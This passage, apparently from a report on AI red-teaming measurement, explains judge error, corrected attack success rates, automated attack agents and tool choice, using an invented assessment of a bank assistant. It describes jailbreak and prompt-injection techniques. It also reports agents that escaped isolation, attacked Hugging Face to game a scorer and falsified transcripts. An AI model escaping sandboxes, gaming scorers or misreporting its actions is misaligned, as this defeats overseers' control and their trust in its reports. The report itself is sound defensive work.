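Comparing individual verdicts can reveal disagreements between judges that don't show up in the ASR. If two judges each count 20 successes among the same 100 replies, but with no overlap, both report an ASR of 20% even though they disagree on 40 replies (D = 40%).

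The rate at which the two judges disagreed, D, was above 5%, the researchers' threshold for concern, in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading. Two judges deciding by coin toss would disagree about half the time, so random mistakes cannot explain 97%. The judges probably applied opposite definitions of success in that category, or someone reversed one set of labels.

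Because disagreement does not show which judge is right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the other verdicts, and they treated its labels as correct. Against those labels, garak's detectors were 72% accurate and Grok was 89% accurate. The table shows how much the result varied.

| Category | garak's detector | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
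| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

garak's detectors did better than Grok in four categories, including the last two before the average. Both judges did badly on Topic, which suggests that the category needs a clearer definition of success. A majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

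Most of the improvement came from replacing a few bad detectors with a model judge. The first few replacements raised accuracy to 81.9% and added $0.15 to a scan that cost just under $15. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements. Replacing the rest lowered it slightly and brought the added cost to $5.25. The bank could therefore use a model judge only where it improves accuracy and keep the existing rules for everything else.

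These accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which is also a language model and may share some of Grok's mistakes. The study's first author labelled 200 replies by hand to check GPT-5.2, which agreed with 93% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.85 out of a possible 1. If GPT-5.2 is wrong 7% of the time, each accuracy figure could be off by up to 7 points. Even if all those errors favoured Grok, Grok would still lead by about 82% to 79%. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than 17 points.

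The human check provides much weaker support for the results in single categories. The 200 replies covered 25 categories, an average of eight each, and GPT-5.2 counted four false successes in the encoding category alone. All the labels also came from one person with a stake in the result.

garak's maintainers now publish accuracy scores for some of its detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that the scores come from comparing each detector's verdicts with labels written partly by people and partly by language models. It gives a detector's precision (the share of its reported hits that are real) and its recall (the share of real hits that it catches). The F1 score combines the two, and garak rates anything above 0.8 as excellent. A detector with precision and recall of 0.81 would earn that rating, although nearly one in five of its reported hits would be false and it would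 miss nearly one in five of the real ones.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low ASR. Suppose 5% of attacks on the assistant really work, and the judge is right 90% of the time, both when an attack works and when it fails. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed, and the judge counts 45 of them. The other 950 fail, but the judge wrongly counts 95 as successes. It therefore reports an ASR of 14%, and about two-thirds of the 140 successes it counted are false.

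The general formula uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures.

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for diagnostic tests:

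true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors push low rates up and high rates down. With the judge in the example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 50%, but a true rate of 80% would be reported as 74%. A well-defended assistant will therefore tend to look worse than it is, and fixes to it will look less effective than they are. If the bank cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 14% to 10.8%.

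To use the correction, the bank has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Suppose people label 100 successful attacks and 100 failed ones, and the judge gets 90 right in each group. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected rate of 5% a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 12%. This wide range contains the true rate. An ordinary confidence interval around the uncorrected 14% would run from about 12% to 16% and miss it.

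Lee and colleagues also recommend collecting more labels for whichever group contributes more uncertainty. When most attacks fail, the judge's false alarms contribute the most. With 180 labelled failures and 20 labelled successes, the margin in the example would shrink from 7.5 points to about 6 without extra labelling.

### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity called Youden's J. J is 0.8 for the judge in the example and zero for a judge that guesses. As J approaches zero, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for judges marking exam answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.52 on maths answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on biology answers from Gemma 3. A judge with a J of 0.09 is so close to guessing that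 the corrected rate would be nearly worthless.

Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's errors on one model and using the results to correct another model's score. In one of the biology comparisons, doing this led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. That comparison used exam answers rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to both. The bank should therefore label some replies from every model it compares.

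When a weak judge finds no successful attacks, no correction can recover the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a judge for customer transaction agents, gives an example in which the judge detects about 20% of failures. If such a judge raised no false alarms and reported a 10% failure rate, the true rate would be about 50%. If it reported zero, the corrected rate would also be zero, however many failures it had missed.

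A judge's errors can also change when the target is under attack, because attacks can produce strange or garbled replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four specialised judges, including HarmBench's classifier, with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set, where half the replies were harmful, the judges' accuracy was often only about 50%.

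Accuracy over a complete run should be higher than that result suggests, because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of flagged replies that really were harmful. Its counts imply 22%, but the percentage printed next to them is 78%.

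The study has more useful evidence that repeated attempts can inflate a reported ASR. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a failure for a success. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its reported successes that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several reported successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. They also found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so adding more judges does not replace reading some of the replies.

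### Many tries at the same target

An attack with a low single-try attack success rate can still pose a large risk if it is repeated. If each independent try has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 tries works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of succeeding on each try. If 2% of requests always work and the others never do, the average is still 2%, but trying each request 50 times will succeed for only 2% of them. To tell these cases apart, testers have to repeat each request and record its results separately. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents SABER, a method that predicts the success rate over many tries from a small number of them.

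Repeated tries also affect the confidence interval. If the bank sends 100 prompts five times each, it gets 500 replies, but replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Treating them as 500 independent results would make the interval too narrow. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) proposes the bootstrap for such data. In the simplest version, a program draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all five replies to each. It calculates the ASR, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

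garak now calculates bootstrap intervals by default when it has at least 30 samples. The interval allows for a detector's mistakes if garak has measurements of its sensitivity and specificity, and otherwise assumes that the detector is perfect. A narrow interval may therefore mean only that nobody has measured the detector.

The right interval also depends on what the bank wants to know. CAISI distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The interval for the wider population is larger because the score also depends on which questions were selected. The bank normally needs this larger interval because attackers will not limit themselves to its 100 prompts.

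### When no attack succeeds

If 100 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be close to 3%. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 3% is roughly the upper 95% confidence limit. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

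If testers send 100 attacks and the judge records no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent tries would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. The limit assumes that the judge catches every successful attack. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 6%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers sent.

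### Comparing two rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under the old one, however many patients took part.

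Jailbreak studies often make a similar mistake by comparing success rates based on different numbers of tries. A one-shot rate is the share of requests for which a single reply counts as a success. A best-of-many rate, which Chouldechova and colleagues call "Top-1", is the share for which at least one of several replies does. Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. GCG got one final reply per request, while the new attack drew eight replies at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, or 392 in total, and a scoring model then chose the most promising one for the judge. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

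To test how much the extra tries mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 100 requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 replies at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made replies more random. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. Much of the apparent strength of Huang and colleagues' attack therefore came from combining repetition with randomness.

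A second experiment used 160 requests from a study in which Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods. They gave each jailbreak about 50 tries but sent the plain requests, with no jailbreak, only once, and 31% of these succeeded on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times with very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%.

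The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Settings that make a model's output very random can also produce garbled text that judges mistake for compliance, so the true rate for plain requests may be below 83%. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should show that it succeeds more often than asking the same question 50 times.

A best-of-many rate suits a threat model with a persistent attacker, while a one-shot rate is closer to what an ordinary customer who asks once would experience. The bank can report both, as long as it never compares one assistant's one-shot rate with another's best-of-many rate.

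Even with equal numbers of tries, an attack success rate (ASR) can be invalid because the requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues' collection includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the collection's ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would clearly be allowed, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on such requests may show only that the model answers harmless questions.

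The judge's errors can also make one target look more vulnerable than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks really work on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, it labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes. On system B, it labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes. The reported attack success rate is therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, although the two are equally vulnerable. A comparison can be unfair even when it uses the same judge for both systems and the judge's overall accuracy is the same on each.

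In practice, changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored the same jailbreak on two Claude models with two judges:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

A bank choosing between these models would have picked Haiku based on the first judge's results and Sonnet based on the second's. It would have needed people to read a sample of both models' replies before trusting either result.

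Testers can show that a weakness exists without a valid ASR. If the assistant emails one customer's balance to another during a test, and the testers confirm it by checking the mailbox, the bank has a finding whatever the overall rate. The rate matters when the bank wants to compare models, measure the effect of a repair or estimate how often an attack would work.

### What has to accompany a reported rate

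A reader can interpret an ASR only if the report also gives:

- the target's version and settings, and whether the testers attacked the model alone or the complete application
- the source of the attacks, the access and budget that the testers allowed, and the definition of success
- the number of goals, the number of tries at each, and whether the rate counts single attempts or goals reached at least once
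- the judge's name and version, and its error rates on hand-labelled replies from this target under these attacks
- the raw counts, a confidence interval and the method used to calculate it, and the number of replies that the judge could not score

For example, the bank's testers might report that they sent 200 different requests for another customer's data to the complete assistant, ten times each. The judge flagged 40 of the 2,000 replies, and a person confirmed 31 of these as real leaks. The leaks came from 12 of the requests, so 6% of the requests worked at least once in ten tries, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. The person also read 300 randomly chosen replies that the judge had passed and found no leaks. Even so, about 1% of the 1,960 replies that the judge passed, or roughly 20, could still contain leaks.

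## How much of the work can be automated?

The bank's testers have to choose the goals, write the attacks, send them and judge the replies before they can report a success rate. They then have to decide how serious each successful attack is and write the report. Software already sends nearly all the attacks and writes many of them. There is less evidence for automating the other tasks, and much of it comes from one company, Dreadnode, which sells a platform for automated red teaming.

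### Generating and running attacks

Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Each challenge hides a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked, so nobody needs a judge. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 language-model challenges. The study used the speed, volume and content of each session to decide whether a person or a program was sending the messages. People who used a program on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

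These percentages count pairs of one person and one challenge. Only about 2% of single attempts succeeded. More than half of the "automated" pairs also included manual work:

| Approach | Pairs of person and challenge | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Program and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual work only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |

The participants chose their own challenges and methods, so the groups may not be comparable. On one challenge 85% of participants used a program, and on another 1% did. But the choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. A rough calculation from the study's rounded figures suggests that the manual group would have solved about 48% of its challenges if it had faced the same mix as the automated group.

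Effort probably explains more of the difference in success rates. An automated session contained 473 attempts on average and a manual one 8. Mulla and colleagues' first sorting rule also classified any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who sent three messages and left was counted as a manual failure. People who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and more determined as well. Some of the bias favors manual sessions, because someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to automate it. The study is good evidence that persistent, automated attackers succeed more often, but it doesn't show that giving everyone else a program would have raised their success rate by 22 percentage points.

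Mulla and colleagues suggest that people look for promising ideas and let programs try the variations. Two challenges show what each is good at. In one, a chatbot had to keep a database table secret. A program sent it 614 slightly different requests, more than most people would have tried. The last request misspelled the table's name, and the chatbot said it was refusing but then printed the table's contents. In the other challenge, a person succeeded in 12 messages by presenting the request as part of a riddle.

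In a second Dreadnode study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 70 Crucible challenges, including some against classical models, without human involvement in the attacks. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human player, then wrote and ran its own Python code for up to 100 steps. Most models had ten tries at each challenge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best, solving 43 challenges at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its runs.

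It succeeded in 62% of runs on prompt injection, 32% on model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) and 26% on exploiting the software around a model. It never extracted a hidden system prompt in the three challenges that called for it. It succeeded 65% of the time on challenges rated easy and 14% on those rated hard.

Dawson and colleagues also report that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. This comparison is unfair to the people. Mulla and colleagues measured human times on Crucible from the first submission to the successful one, including nights and weekends, and the human averages in AIRTBench, which reach 2,440 hours, appear to have been measured the same way. The models also rarely solved the hardest challenges. Three models solved one that took people an average of 1,297 hours, but each in only one run out of ten. Nearly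 all the challenges were public and the models had internet access, so some may have remembered or looked up a published solution.

There seem to be no published AIRTBench scores for 2026 models, but results on conventional hacking tests suggest that current agents would score far higher than the 2025 models did. A June 2026 newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists GPT-5.5 as solving 96.3% of OpenAI's professional capture-the-flag tasks within 12 tries. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. These tests involve breaking into ordinary computers, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent could persuade the bank's assistant to misuse its email tool.

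Attack generation is also moving beyond loops such as PAIR and TAP. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents automated red teaming through large-scale self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. The bank needs varied attacks as well as a higher success rate, because 50 wordings of the same trick reveal only one weakness. *AutoPI* (2026) uses a taxonomy of prompt injections to search for attacks that differ substantially. It also points out that nobody can compare the coverage of current automated methods, partly because some draw their strategies from unpublished lists. A tester still has to check what an automated run tried and what it left out.

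### An agent that runs the test

Dreadnode's red-teaming agent, which Dheekonda and colleagues described in May 2026, combines these steps. The operator types an objective in ordinary English, such as finding out whether a model will write phishing emails. The agent then works through four steps:

1. It chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scorers, and writes a Python script that combines them.
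2. It runs the script against the target and monitors progress.
3. It reads the output and summarises the best attacks, the success rate and the number of trials.
4. It files each result with the prompt, the reply, a severity rating and the matching entries in standards such as OWASP's.

The operator can then ask for a multi-turn attack, or the same attack in another language, without describing the target again. A tester can still inspect the script and rerun it.

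In the published demonstration, the agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model released by Meta in 2025. The operator supplied 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias, and wrote no code. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and a graph-based relative of TAP called GAP. It sent some prompts unchanged and altered each of the others through translation, encoding, role-play or a false claim that safety rules did not apply. It ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 85%.

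That figure needs unpacking. It matches the 573 attacks that the platform recorded as findings, divided by all 674:

| Severity | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | 232 |
| High | 141 |
| Medium | 48 |
| Low | 152 |
| No finding | 101 |

The platform also sorted the same 674 attacks by outcome, into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The full and partial jailbreaks total 421, which is also the number of attacks rated medium severity or above, so the 152 low-severity findings seem to be refusals. Without them the ASR would be 62.5%, or 59.5% if only full jailbreaks counted.

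Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and Dheekonda and colleagues give no error rate for its judgments. They also did not report how often Llama Scout complied when the agent made the same kind of request without a jailbreak, so some of the "jailbreaks" may not have bypassed any safeguard. Llama Scout was also an easy target. In July 2026, two of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran.

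Dheekonda and colleagues claim in their subtitle to cut the work "from weeks to hours", but they did not compare the agent with experts working by hand. They say that the three-hour demonstration covered a limited set of attacks and goals, and that, in their own unpublished experience, a full assessment takes days. They acknowledge that the agent can misunderstand an objective or choose a poor strategy, that its scorers make mistakes, and that no catalogue of attacks is complete. They have not tested whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, and operators need access to its platform to use the agent. The demonstration is still convincing evidence that an agent can assemble and run a large test without a programmer.

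It is weaker evidence that software can decide how much a weakness matters. The platform sets severity from the type of goal and the judge's score. It always rates a leaked system prompt with a score of 0.9 or more as critical, even though the bank's prompt may contain nothing secret. It has no separate category for a confident wrong answer about overdraft fees, which is the harm in the bank's second threat model. Operators can correct the outcome and severity of any finding, and the platform then recalculates the totals. The bank should make these corrections before anyone reads the automatically generated report, because a tidy PDF that references four standards can make an unchecked score look like fact.

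### What people still did at Microsoft

When Microsoft announced PyRIT in 2024, it said its red team had used the tool to pick a category of harm, generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the replies from one of its Copilot assistants in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft published no timed comparison, but the saving is plausible because people couldn't write that many prompts and score the replies by hand in a few hours.

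A person still supplied the first harmful prompts, chose the strategy and examined the areas where PyRIT found problems. Microsoft described the toolkit as "not a replacement" for manual red teaming, because people were often needed to find the blind spots. For example, PyRIT could produce a thousand variations on violent content without showing that the team had forgotten to test for fraud.

A year later, after testing more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed automation and "the human element" as separate lessons. People on the team decided which risks mattered for each product, designed attacks that passed through several parts of a system, and defined harms that no existing test covered, as with the telephone scam. They also judged replies that model judges could not reliably assess, for three reasons:

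- A model judge could recognise hate speech, but medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons required experts.
- Most safety training and testing was in English, so people who knew other languages and cultures had to adapt the prompts and sometimes the definition of harm.
- Whether a reply would hurt a distressed user depended on how a person would feel on reading it.

The first reason has probably weakened most, because current models have much more technical knowledge than those of early 2025. A model could also draft the prompts for other languages, though somebody would have to check them. Choosing priorities, however, depends on which risks the organisation is willing to accept. A model can list leaked balances, wrong overdraft advice and insulting replies as risks for the bank to test, and may well include some that the staff missed. The bank still has to decide which of these would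 justify delaying the release, since a wrong decision would harm the bank and its customers.

A red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described a similar division of work, in which experts from different fields must supply the first examples and principles for an automated tool. The interviewee called this stage, when a field has no data or templates to build on, the "cold-start". The bank would ask fraud investigators and call-centre staff for examples before generating thousands of variations.

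The 2026 evidence shows that agents can now do more of the technical work, but not that they can take over these decisions. Dreadnode's agent recommends attack methods, but its demonstration began with goals from a prepared dataset. OpenAI is investing in models that continuously test the barriers around its research systems, where people can state in advance the goal that nothing should get out. Even at generating attacks, hundreds of people together did better than an automated search in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests. Newer agents might match the human group, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them.

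### Keeping an autonomous tester within bounds

An agent that can attack the bank's assistant can also attack other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could turn software flaws into working attacks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed to be mainly a way to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents were the subjects of this test, but a red-teaming agent also has a target to break, tools for running code and an automatic scorer.

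The isolation failed at a service that the agents legitimately needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents could install software through a shared package manager. They wrote messages into it and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. The bank should therefore give each testing agent its own sandbox, with the necessary packages already installed and no shared service it can write to. The network should allow connections only to the test copy of the assistant, and any passwords in the sandbox should work only there.

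Budgets limit risk as well as cost. The agents seldom gave up, even on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the incident were also using an unusually large amount of reasoning. A red-team assessment will contain impossible tasks too, because some attacks on a well-defended system cannot succeed. AIRTBench did not let models give up before the step limit, and on average a failed run used nearly six times as much text as a successful one. The bank should cap the time, calls and money for each goal, and accept "no attack found" as a valid result so that the agent has less reason to cheat.

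The stop conditions should be in place before the run begins. Software outside the agent's control should end the run if the agent contacts a system outside the agreed scope, uses a password the testers did not supply, or tries to change its own logs. Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop everything. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on this evaluation. The company estimates its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

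Ordinary safeguards also help. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Red teams often remove such safeguards so that the model will write attacks. The bank can give a less restricted model no tools and use it only to write the attack messages, while a separate program limited to a fixed list of actions sends them.

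The testers also have to protect the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. The bank should record network traffic and tool calls on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and compare them with the agent's account. People will not be able to read all of these records. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

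## How do the tools fit together in one assessment?

Whether people or agents run the tools, somebody has to decide which ones to use and in what order. Somebody also has to turn thousands of scores in several formats into a short list of weaknesses that the bank can fix.

### How the threat model decides the tools

CSET compares a red team's tools with those of people hired to break into a bank vault. A team that imitates a burglar needs lockpicks. A team that imitates a con artist needs information about the staff, and carrying lockpicks might give it away. Software tools also have a threat model built in, because their developers decided what the tools send and what counts as success. If that threat model differs from the client's, a test that finds no problems can create false confidence.

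| Threat to the bank | What the tool has to do | Reasonable choice | Choice that would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tampered with the downloaded model | Read the files without loading them | Picklescan, or Fickling with its machine-learning allowlist | Any tool that loads the model first |
| A customer keeps trying to get another customer's data | Hold a conversation and adapt | PyRIT or Promptfoo | A scan that sends single messages |
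| An outsider plants a letter | Put a document in the store and check outgoing mail | PyRIT with a mailbox check | A scan through the chat window |
| An ordinary customer asks about overdraft fees | Compare the answer with the bank's documents | Giskard's document check | Jailbreak probes |
| A thief alters a payment | Change only what a thief controls | ART with the bank's own rules | Any tool that sends prompts |

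Of the 23 resources in CSET's survey, five only help testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET sorts the other 18, which run tests, by how much they leave to the user. Benchmark-style tools come with their own prompts and procedure, so they are quick to run but hard to adapt. They also need a developer to add new attacks, and many are no longer actively developed. Harness-style tools, such as Inspect, can test many kinds of system, but the team has to supply the tests and often some code. Even with a harness, a team without programmers may be limited to the threat models that came with the tool.

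More than half of the testing tools used AI judges, but CSET found none that explicitly supported human scoring. Dheekonda and colleagues describe a platform that fills this gap by letting reviewers record their reasons when they correct a verdict.

CSET offers more than 20 questions for choosing a tool, which fall into six groups:

- Can the tool reach the whole system? The bank needs one that can upload letters, or that its developers can extend to do so.
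- Does it imitate the right attacker, and does the team need depth or breadth?
- Will a fixed set of inputs do, or must testers adapt them? Would the tool send private data to an outside service?
- Can these testers operate it? Some tools have a graphical interface, while others require commands or Python code.
- What does it report? A success rate without the full log gives the team no way to check the verdicts.
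- Does anybody still maintain it?

### The bank's assessment, stage by stage

The following assessment, including every number, is invented to show how results move from one tool to the next. The numbers are not evidence of how well any tool works.

| Stage | Input | Tool | What passes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | System design, bank policies | Meetings and a written threat model | Goals, limits and a test copy of the system |
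| File scan | Downloaded model files | Picklescan, Fickling | Approved files and their hashes |
| Benchmark baseline | Public requests, ordinary customer tasks | Inspect | Scores to compare with later versions |
| Fixed-probe scan | Stock attacks | garak | Techniques that worked |
| Adaptive and manual attacks | Those techniques and the bank's goals | PyRIT, human testers | Successful conversations |
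| Retrieval and email | Invented customers, planted letters | Direct queries, PyRIT, Giskard | Faults that may explain earlier successes |
| Fraud classifier | Fraudulent payments, rules on feasible changes | ART, fraud investigators | Altered payments that passed |
| Confirmation | All the hits so far | People | Findings and saved attacks |
| Fixes | Findings | Developers | A repaired test copy |
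| Retest | Saved attacks, the original goals | The same tools | Open and closed findings |

**Scope.** The testers list the five threats in the first table and 12 goals for an attacker in the chat window, such as learning another customer's balance. They build a test copy of the assistant with 30 invented customers, each with a unique account number. They also decide the minimum testing each part needs. OWASP recommends setting this minimum in advance and reporting any untested threat as a finding, which makes it harder for a team to skip tests unnoticed when it runs out of time.

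**File scan.** The download has 14 files: nine with weights in safetensors format, four text files and one pickle of training settings. Picklescan and Fickling both flag the same import in the pickle. A tester reads the pickle's instructions without running them and finds nothing malicious. The bank deletes the pickle anyway, because the assistant doesn't need it, and records hashes of the other 13 files.

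**Benchmark baseline.** Inspect sends JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to the model alone, then to the complete assistant. The judge counts nine harmful replies from the model and four from the assistant, so the bank's instructions and filter seem to help. But the assistant refuses 11 of the harmless requests, while the model refuses five. The testers then give the assistant 60 ordinary customer tasks, and it completes 57.

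In the fixed-probe scan, garak sends the assistant 2,000 prompts five times each. Its detectors flag 430 of the 10,000 replies, spread across 118 of the prompts. A tester skims the flagged replies the same day and notices two techniques that clearly worked. The assistant tends to accept users' claims that they work for the bank, and it answers encoded requests that the filter cannot decode.

**Adaptive and manual attacks.** The testers give both techniques to PyRIT's attacker model as suggested openings. PyRIT runs TAP and Crescendo five times each against each of the 12 goals, for 120 runs in total. It records 21 successes across seven goals. For three of those goals, the assistant had made up a balance and the judge wrongly scored it as a leak. The testers can tell because they know the fictional customers' actual balances.

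Human testers spend six days on the same goals and their own ideas, and report 11 suspicious replies. Without using a stock jailbreak, one tester poses as a worried relative and asks whether a customer's salary has arrived, and the assistant confirms that it has.

**Retrieval and email.** The testers first bypass the model. They query the document index 40 times with the wrong customer's credentials, and three queries return another customer's letter. The bank had uploaded all three letters before it started labelling documents with their owners. The testers then use the email tool to write to ten addresses that are not on the customer's account, and it sends all ten messages.

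Next, they upload 50 letters with planted instructions and try each one ten times. The mailbox check finds 38 misdirected emails, caused by nine of the letters. They also use Giskard to ask 200 questions about fees, and it flags 17 answers. Six of those answers are wrong, all because an old fee sheet is still in the store.

These tests also explain some of PyRIT's results. For two of its goals, the assistant revealed a real balance because the faulty search had supplied the letter. Without the direct queries, the developers might have spent a week rewriting the assistant's instructions when the fault was in the index.

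To test a bank's fraud classifier, the testers start with 400 fraudulent payments that it catches. An ART search with the bank's rules built in gets altered versions of 40 of them past the classifier, but investigators judge that a thief could make only seven of these altered payments. The investigators also try splitting large transfers, which gets another 12 payments through, all of them feasible. In total, the classifier misses 19 of the 400 payments, or just under 5%, after a change that a thief could make.

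### From 588 hits to seven findings

The testers now have 588 raw hits. They group repeats of the same prompt, goal, letter or payment into one case, and people check every case.

| Source | Raw hits | Separate cases | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scan | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed-probe scan | 430 | 118 | 31 |
| PyRIT conversations | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Human testers | 11 | 8 | 5 |
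| Direct tests of search and email | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Planted letters | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| Answers about fees | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| Fraud classifier | 52 | 52 | 19 |
| Total | 588 | 229 | 87 |

At five minutes per case, checking 229 cases takes about 19 hours, whereas checking all 588 hits separately would take 49 hours. The testers also read a sample of replies that the judges passed, as NVISO's tester did.

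The 87 confirmed cases have seven underlying causes:

1. The email tool will write to any address.
2. The document search ignores who owns older letters.
3. The assistant believes people who claim to be staff or relatives.
4. The filter cannot read encoded text.
5. An old fee sheet is still in the document store.
6. The fraud classifier misses split transfers.
7. It also misses slightly smaller transfers made after a short wait.

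The fixed-probe scan produced 73% of the raw hits but contributed to only two of the seven findings. The tests that bypassed the model produced 13 hits and exposed the two faults that matter most. A chart of raw hits by tool would therefore give the bank's managers a poor idea of where the most serious risks are.

Before the retest, the developers restrict the email tool to the address on the account, relabel the old letters and delete the fee sheet. They make the filter decode text, add a fraud rule that totals a customer's transfers over a day, retrain the classifier, and tell the assistant not to trust claims about identity.

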